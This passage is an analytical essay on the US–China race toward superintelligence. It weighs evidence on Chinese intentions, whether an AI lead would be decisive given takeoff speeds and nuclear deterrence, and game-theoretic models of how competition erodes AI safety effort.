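Critics of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view can accept most of his evidence and still doubt that it should change American policy. Public plans are a poor guide to what a secretive government intends, and may be an even worse guide to what its laboratories are doing, because they could be building towards ASI without calling it that. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose AI system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, though Qian thinks most technical readers would recognise their work as an attempt at it. She doubts that they are hiding anything, since automating software work is useful whatever a company thinks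 about AGI. The Wire China similarly says it is a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic growth means Chinese labs are not aiming for the frontier.

Intentions can also change quickly, as Stalin's did in two weeks. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance, but he worried about what would happen if it became convinced, because a country that starts late has to pay more to catch up. Scientists who believe in AGI already have some access to China's leadership. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session where Xi spoke about AI.

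Defence planners often prefer to look at what a rival could do and ignore what it says it wants. The missile gap shows the weakness of that approach. The 1958 estimate was based largely on what Soviet industry could produce. It was roughly right that the Soviets could have built hundreds of missiles, but it was wrong because they chose not to. Planners who look only at capabilities will tend to assume that a rival is doing everything it can. Because so many AI skills have both peaceful and military uses, these planners would then count almost any successful AI company as evidence of a race.

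The more warning a change in Chinese intentions would give, the more American policy should probably depend on those intentions. For a state-led sprint, the Chinese government would have to gather scarce chips from many companies, and outsiders might well notice. In that case the United States could reasonably hold back until it saw the signs, especially while its own laboratories were ahead. Satellites eventually provided this kind of warning about missiles. But a private company that set off an intelligence explosion in data centres it already owned would give much less warning, and Beijing might be as surprised as Washington.

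## Would the first superintelligence give a decisive advantage?

Whatever Beijing and Washington intend, they have much less reason to fear each other's laboratories if coming first to ASI would not bring dominance. Advocates of racing assume that it would, and many of their critics accept this for the sake of argument. But a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder dominate even nuclear-armed rivals, depends on a chain of four events:

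1. One state is ahead when AI starts to improve itself rapidly.
2. Its lead grows faster than rivals can close it.
3. It turns better AI into far greater military power.
4. That power overcomes its rivals' nuclear weapons.

If any of the four events does not happen, the leader might still be richer and stronger than everyone else, but it could not dictate to them. As a made-up example, if each event has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 24%. The real probabilities would depend heavily on the speed of the intelligence explosion, since a state that gained the equivalent of fifty years of technology in one year would find the military steps much easier.

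Mateusz also argues that one can believe an AI that could confer world domination is possible, yet doubt that the United States could build one soon enough under present conditions to justify a national project.

### How far ahead the leader would be

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In September the gap was still measured in months. These comparisons cover only released models, so the real gap would be larger if American companies are keeping much better models to themselves.

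The main reason to expect the American lead to last is computing power. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described gigawatt-scale American data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He said the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI counted. Computing power would matter even more during an intelligence explosion, because it determines how many copies of an AI researcher a country can run. Washington has given up some of this advantage by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Analysts quoted in *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security, consider that decision a threat to the American lead.

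Distillation also reduces the lead, because a developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can skip much of the work of finding out how to produce them. Two CNAS researchers describe Chinese developers doing this through unauthorised access to American models, to make up for their shortage of chips. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

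A company can stop distillation by keeping a model private, and it might well do so once the model was valuable enough for doing research. The company would lose sales, but the American lead could grow just when it mattered most. Theft is harder to prevent. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites RAND research finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. If China stole a finished model a month after an American company trained it, a lead of seven months would shrink to one. China would still have fewer chips to run the model on, and its researchers might not know how to build the next one.

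Mueller suggests in the same volume that China might even prefer to come second, because it could copy discoveries that American companies had paid for and try to put them to use faster. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes considers the reverse case, in which a surprise breakthrough, perhaps connected with China's strength in robotics, puts Beijing ahead. He suggests that Washington could then try to steal the technology, though he notes that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for that sort of espionage for decades.

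The United States will probably lead by some months if an intelligence explosion starts soon. That lead would be worth little if AI kept improving at an ordinary pace, because rivals would reach the same level before the leader could do much with it.

### Whether the lead would grow

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three speeds of take-off, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The speed depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system and how hard the system is to improve. Effort would rise sharply once the system could help improve itself, but further improvement might also become harder as researchers used up the easy ideas. Bostrom thought a fast take-off would probably leave one project far ahead, because two projects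 are unlikely to begin taking off within days of each other. In a slow take-off, several projects could advance together, and a moderate one could produce either outcome.

Later work has tried to measure the resistance. Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, the pace is steady. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows and the explosion dies out.

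In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a more detailed model of this kind in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three extra years would be a large lead by today's standards, but much less than the gap between medieval swordsmen and modern Marines that Amodei uses to illustrate his argument.

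The best recent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had access to Anthropic's internal information and examined how much AI was speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

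Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier in response. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the company could hire the best people in the world.

Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but treats it as a separate question whether progress would then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback loop into three stages:

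- **Better AI does more research work.** This effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models recently produced a large increase in useful labour.
- **More labour adds to total research effort.** Researchers also need chips for experiments. A doubling of the pace without a matching acceleration in computing power rules out the strictest views of this bottleneck, but a shortage of chips could still slow things down later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs.
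- **More effort produces better AI.** The evidence here is only slightly more favourable than before.

He concludes that either outcome is still possible. He adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and he doubts the world could handle that. But a steady threefold speed-up would probably not by itself give one state an unbeatable lead, because a rival a few months behind would soon have automated researchers of its own.

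Sceptics point to how AI performs in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This weakens forecasts based on benchmarks, but it does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic. An assistant that completes many short tasks can speed up research considerably even if it can't work unsupervised for long.

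### What six months is worth

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A developer six months ahead is therefore about 1.67 doublings ahead, so its models could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival's. The best public models have reached about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, so a rival six months behind would be at about eight and a half hours.

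That ratio will still be 3.2 next year if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and the rival stays six months behind. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a six-month lag would mean a factor of about ten. If distillation or theft instead cut the lag to two months at today's pace, the factor would fall to about 1.5. The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on the pace of research and the security of American laboratories.

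Even a factor of ten would not show that one state could defeat another. Time horizons are most informative about work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and few problems in war can be checked this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests also included work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A general's problems are probably more like these tasks than like debugging.

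A state with weaker models could also make up some of the difference by running more copies, or by splitting long tasks into shorter ones and having people connect the results. The military value of being able to complete longer tasks might increase in jumps. If attacking a command network takes 20 hours of expert work, a model that can handle 27-hour tasks may succeed where one limited to eight and a half hours would usually fail. If the attack takes five hours, or 500, the difference between the two models may hardly matter.

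### From better AI to military power

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to advance every military technology at once. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted about 100 hours. History offers some support for the idea that general advances matter more than particular weapons. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of the marine chronometer. Its makers meant it for merchant ships, but it let European navies find their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them.

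The main objection is that armed forces take a long time to absorb such advances. In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but after a long delay, and that they favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best models would matter less than engineers, training and factories, of which China has a great many. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig similarly told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it.

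Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that turning an AI's invention into military power would take time. If an AI invented a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, somebody would still have to build factories and make countless small design decisions, and then the armed forces would have to reorganise and practise. These decisions involve people with conflicting interests and private information, and Fearon does not think intelligence alone can remove such conflicts. He also expects AI-guided weapons to help defenders more than attackers on land, because an attacker has to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate fire are most dangerous.

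Advocates can reply that a superintelligent system, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption by designing the factory, running the robots in it and rewriting the training manual. This is a strong reply if ASI also brings capable robots. Even then, someone would have to mine the metal and assemble the first generation of machines, which would take longer than the leader's current lead of a few months.

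Cyber warfare is the most likely exception, because software doesn't need factories. Fearon concedes that a state whose AI could detect every intrusion into its own systems and disable its enemy's communications might gain a lot, at least for a short time. But if both sides had these tools, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, and both might become more reluctant to start a war.

Superior technology has also often failed to produce political control. Mateusz notes that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far more power than its opponents. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age tools and have still driven off outsiders who tried to establish contact. These examples show that a side strong enough to destroy a country may be unable to rule it without sacrificing more than it is willing to. They don't show what a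 government would do if it believed its survival was at stake and did not care whom it killed.

A state might instead gain dominance through its economy. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Stokes examines several ways AGI could increase or reduce American and Chinese power, and concludes that dominance would not be automatic. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring real military advantages but thinks people will easily overstate them.

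### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it because it could destroy cities in return. More tanks, better drones or a larger economy would not change this. To overcome this deterrent, the country leading in AI would need to either destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

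To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and hit them all at almost the same moment. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is about 13%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one weapon survives and could destroy a city. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of success.

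This calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent, but an attacker's best hope of defeating a nuclear force is to find something that all the weapons share. A cyberattack on the command system could in principle disable many of them at once. Fearon proposes isolating that system more thoroughly from outside networks, and combining strong encryption with paper tables of random codes, which a distant computer cannot read. Goldstein and Salib (2025) add in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons are primitive by modern standards, since the first ones contained no computers.

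Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Submarines are the hardest to find, but Pruet and colleagues illustrate how that could change. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the next decade would bring a century's worth of progress. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would then begin its first patrol facing sensors it was not designed to evade. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and Goldstein and Salib note that physics limits how much usable sound can travel through churning seawater.

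Any state that saw this coming would respond. Fearon lists many options, among them:

- decoys, and bombers that stay in the air
- missiles that change course at random, which no AI could predict without the relevant information
- small nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's country in advance
- missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy navy.

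Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Much therefore depends on timing. Countermeasures can take years, while an intelligence explosion might take months. But the attacker would need time to manufacture sensors and drones, and a rival that noticed could use that time to protect its weapons. The danger is greatest for a country with a small nuclear force and a government that reacts slowly. China had roughly 600 warheads at the start of 2025, far fewer than the United States or Russia. Fearon's confidence applies to nuclear forces prepared to survive an attack.

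He is less confident about what he calls "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which players invent new rules as they go. He does not know what anyone could do if an AI could brainwash the people who control the missiles. He considers this fanciful, and thinks no policy could protect against AI if critics may imagine it having any power at all. It is reasonable to set such powers aside to keep the argument useful, but doing so does not show that ASI would lack them.

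Even successful countermeasures could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib describe how governments might let more people order a nuclear launch, in case drones kill the president, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly tells them not to. Each would make a disarming attack less tempting but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

Even if deterrence held, the country that came second would be worse off. Nuclear threats are credible only when a country's most important interests are at stake, so Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to win conventional wars on other countries' territory. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own soil. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of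 nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker, and having superintelligence would not determine how much a government cared about Taiwan.

None of this makes ASI safe to build. Mateusz stresses that AI could be powerful enough to wreck civilisation without being reliable enough to give one country control of it.

### Why a mistaken belief could be enough

Governments will decide whether to race before anyone knows whether the first superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and they could be as wrong about that as Europe's generals were in 1914 about the advantage of attacking first. According to Frelinger and Mueller, the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is what drives an all-out race.

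The belief does not have to be strong to make racing worthwhile. Suppose that a government counts foreign domination as a loss of 100 and racing as a loss of 3, and thinks racing would halve its chance of being dominated. Racing then makes sense if the government puts its chance of being dominated without racing above 6%. These numbers are made up and leave out the risks of war and of losing control, which could easily reverse the answer. But the example shows why Fearon's arguments might not reassure a defence ministry even if it found them mostly convincing.

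Stokes does not think that AGI would automatically bring dominance, but his report advises Washington to study whether it could stop China from reaching AGI first, including by bombing data centres before the work was finished. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". If Chinese planners read the report, they could reasonably conclude that they need better protection and perhaps a faster programme.

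Kreps sees uncertainty about rivals as the main danger. She notes that from 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and limits, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes that governments and companies publish enough about their tests and computing power for others to follow their progress. She also hopes that AGI could help rivals forecast how a crisis would unfold and so avoid misreading each other. She acknowledges that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic's redactions in the METR assessment show that companies face a similar problem, because the details that would best inform outsiders might also help competitors.

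If the first superintelligence did not give a decisive advantage, a race could leave both countries worse off than before. Mateusz describes a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and displays of strength, in which both sides are better armed but neither has the dominance it sought. Each could still fear that the other was one breakthrough away from dominance.

### What would settle the question

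Some of the evidence could arrive within a year or two, while other parts might never become public.

| | Evidence that would point towards dominance | Evidence that would point away from it |
|---|---|---|
| **The lead** | Chinese models fall further behind once American companies block distillation or keep their best models private | Chinese developers match new American models within weeks, or investigators find that someone has stolen one |
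| **Its growth** | Doubling times keep shrinking while the number of chips stays about the same, and models become good at choosing research directions | AI does nearly all the research, but progress slows because laboratories run short of chips or ideas |
| **Military power** | Armed forces turn AI designs into working weapons in months, or one side's AI repeatedly breaks into well-defended military networks | New designs spend years in procurement, and defenders repair flaws as quickly as attackers find them |
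| **Nuclear weapons** | Navies can track missile submarines continuously, or tests with AI attackers find ways through isolated command systems | Submarines stay hidden from AI-assisted searches, and decoys and isolated systems hold up in exercises |

Researchers could first measure how a lead in AI grows, since AI companies already have data on how more labour and more chips change their progress, but the companies would need to let evaluators publish it. The vulnerability of nuclear forces would be harder to measure. A navy would be unlikely to reveal whether it had learned to track its rival's submarines. Exercises can test parts of a nuclear force, but only a war would test all of it at once.

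## How competition lowers safety effort in theory

A government that believes the first superintelligence will be decisive has a reason to hurry, even if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. Hurrying is harmful mainly if safety work falls behind the rest of development. Most people who have modelled AI races expect this to happen, because safety work and faster development need the same people, chips and time.

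### What speed takes from safety

AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and study how to keep those models safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among American laboratories, starting from the fact that computing power used for one of these purposes is unavailable for the others. Skilled researchers are scarce in the same way. A laboratory that fears losing will move computing power and researchers to whatever improves its models soonest.

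Competition shortens safety testing because testing comes last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how developers respond to a rival's breakthrough by rushing out releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short. The model is finished by then and could be earning money, so each extra week of testing clearly loses revenue, and nobody knows whether it would find anything.

Some safeguards also make the system less useful. If a person has to approve an AI agent's important actions, for example, the agent can work only as fast as that person approves them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this to rival states. If alignment slows the growth of capability, each state does as little alignment work as it can get away with, because the threat of defeat by a rival looks immediate while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future.

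Another problem with value loading, or giving a system the right goals, is that much of it has to happen in order. Researchers train a model, find out what it learned, design a correction, and then see whether the correction still works on a more capable model. Extra staff and chips help with each step, but researchers cannot observe the next model's behaviour until that model exists. Gan assumes that half of safety learning depends only on time and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. On that assumption, four times as much computing power makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. To learn as much in half the time, a laboratory that had been spending 5% of its computing power on safety would have to spend 45%.

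Lost time can therefore be dangerous even if nobody cuts the safety budget. In Gan's main scenario, every laboratory always spends 5% on safety. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Gan assumes the 75% figure, taking it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety knowledge accumulates in the way Gan supposes, time alone could make a large difference to the risk.

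Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would encourage secrecy that keeps the public from debating the risks.

As *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out, all of this assumes that safety work, though it may well help a developer move faster, helps less than other uses of the same money. The assumption is probably false for some safety work. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't make things up, so a company would pay for research on those problems even in a fierce race. Developers are most likely to cut work that only prevents rare disasters or prepares for systems that don't exist yet, which includes most research on controlling ASI.

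### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety as a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*, so a safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster.

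Three numbers describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- μ (mu) is the weight of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race when μ is large, and recklessness often decides it when μ is small.

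The teams' choices in equilibrium depend on what they know. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own, perhaps because nobody can tell which line of research will work. They all choose the same level of safety. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, that level is 0.75. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.75 to it, so its expected gain would be 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and the extra 0.01 risk of disaster in those cases would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal, so it has no reason to change. With *n* teams, the level of safety is μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

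If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions, and the most capable team still wins. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team also wins, and its safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

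The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.5.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The two-team figures are easy to check when *e* is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses half that capability as its safety level. The better of two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead averages 0.5, but the maximum brings average safety slightly below that, so the risk is slightly above 50%.

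The race is bad for the teams as well as for everyone else. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for the expected value of the race to each team before it learns who is ahead. With two teams, public capabilities, μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, that value is about 0.24. If both teams took complete precautions, the more capable one would still win, but the value to each would rise to 0.5.

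### Why knowledge can raise the risk

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. A team that discovers it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, since it will probably lose anyway. Strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful than they would have been in ignorance. With two teams and *e* = 1, the strongest possible team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same as an ignorant team, and all weaker teams choose less. Strong teams give up part of their advantage to take precautions, which brings everyone's scores closer together, so a little extra caution would let more rivals overtake them.

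If teams also learn their rivals' capabilities, the risk can rise or fall. Two teams that find they are nearly equal will both cut safety drastically, because a tiny difference decides the race, while teams that find they are far apart can cut less. In the table, the net effect is to lower the risk slightly at *e* = 0.5 and raise it at *e* = 1. Openness looks worse when capability matters more. With two teams and μ = 3, the risk at *e* = 1 is about 15% if each team knows only its own capability and 30% if all capabilities are public. At *e* = 0.5, the figures are 8% and 16%. The risk is higher with public capabilities because the teams only have to be close for it to be high, whereas with private capabilities both must be weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows.

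Armstrong and colleagues present this result as an example of an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading. The result is awkward for people who want AI companies and governments to be more open with each other, but it depends on the competitor with the highest score always winning, however small the margin.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the 2013 model. A state with a higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much the score matters. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a state wins about 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 10. In the 2013 model, *m* is effectively infinite. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because reducing safety effort then raises a state's chance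 of winning by more.

Luck can also reverse the result about openness. In one example with strong enmity (0.9), public capabilities are riskier than private ones only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, even evenly matched states gain little by undercutting each other, so they become more careful. The behaviour of states that cannot see their rivals' capabilities changes less. Complete ignorance of capabilities is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but this is of little practical use because developers can hardly avoid learning what their own models can do.

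Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and they spent heavily on it. The Americans later went ahead with the first test although some physicists, including Edward Teller, still worried slightly that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory only partly, because Germany had already surrendered by then, so a race with Germany cannot fully explain why they accepted the risk.

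An AI race is probably more decisive now than it would have been in 2013. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and developers now mostly improve existing kinds of system with more computing power and better training. If so, publishing exactly who is ahead could be more dangerous than their moderate cases suggest.

Openness can also make mutual restraint easier to sustain. Neither model can show this, because in both each side chooses its safety level once and never responds to the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Gan finds that if laboratories immediately published their discoveries, not just their test scores,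 none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications.

### How much safety a lead buys

The model supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei's claim that a lead lets a developer be careful, and it also puts a limit on how careful. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*). Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. It would overtake, because winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it and losing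 only 0.35.

Suppose, for illustration, that complete precautions would delay a project by a year, so a six-month lead counts as 0.5. If *e* is 1, the leader can spend exactly six months on precautions, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. This is Amodei's rule that a slowdown should be "limited by the lead". If *e* is 0.5, the same lead allows the full year of precautions. The leader can delay its project by twice its lead because its rival would rather come second than take the risks needed to win.

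In this calculation, only the rival's enmity affects how much safety a lead provides. An American lead over China would provide more safety if Chinese leaders thought that losing would be bearable. Talk of an "eternal 1991" reduces that safety, as does any other sign that the winner means to dominate. Advocates of racing want a lead because they think losing would be intolerable, but if Chinese leaders come to see losing the same way, each month of the lead provides less safety.

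The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, because a team gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. Real companies and governments do benefit from a larger lead, so they would be tempted to keep some of it.

A race with one state ahead may be less safe than an even race if the state behind can deploy a dangerous system before the leader finishes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two of them alike. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology gives it a real chance of winning,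 it deploys its most powerful version despite the risk. If it is too far behind to have a real chance, it gives up. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, and the risk of disaster would fall.

So in this model a moderate gap can be the most dangerous position, whereas in the 2013 model with public capabilities it is always a tie. An experiment with human players gives the idea some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a game have far less at stake than governments, so this is better evidence about how people react to being behind than about how states would behave.

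### Whether better safety research gets spent on speed

Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can lead states to take more risks, sometimes enough to make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity (0.3), both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Just above 17%, the state that is behind holds off. An improvement that lowered the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore raise the overall danger, because the state that is behind would no longer hold off.

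Further improvements then reduce the danger again, because the states are already deploying everything they have and cannot become more reckless. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. If the United States and China were going to deploy their most powerful systems whatever the risk, making those systems safer would reduce the danger without leading either state to take more risks.

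The laboratories in Gan's model also give up some of their extra safety to go faster, but not all of it. If safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. The laboratories respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, so the chance falls only to 66%. A rule that made every laboratory devote 25% to safety instead of 5% would lower it to about 54%, even after they had sped up. These laboratories can adjust their pace a little at a time, whereas the states in the other model must choose between a few versions of a technology, so a small improvement can lead them to make a large change. Real decisions about research budgets may be more like the laboratories' gradual adjustments, and decisions about whether to release a model more like the states' choice between versions.

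### More rivals

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column of the table. With more teams, the gap between the best and the second best is usually smaller, and an ignorant team has less chance of winning without skimping on safety. The exception in the 2013 model is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a group of five is more likely to include a strong one.

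In most later models, more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The risk rises because each laboratory's own haste accounts for a smaller share of the danger it faces, and because it has more rivals to take the prize from.

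Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that firms with few competitors may use extra resources to improve safety as well as capability, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. When there are many competitors, giving each firm more resources still brings AGI sooner but makes it more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, which might support governments merging their companies into national projects, but the benefit depends on enmity not rising. In the table, with all capabilities public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 54% risk, and two teams with an enmity of 1 face 52%. If five competing companies became two national projects, and each government saw the other's project as a bid for dominance, almost all the benefit of having fewer teams would disappear.

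### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the weight of capability for a real AI race, so the percentages only show the direction of each factor's effect. The 2013 model may also understate the danger, because it excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, though the paper acknowledges that such teams could exist.

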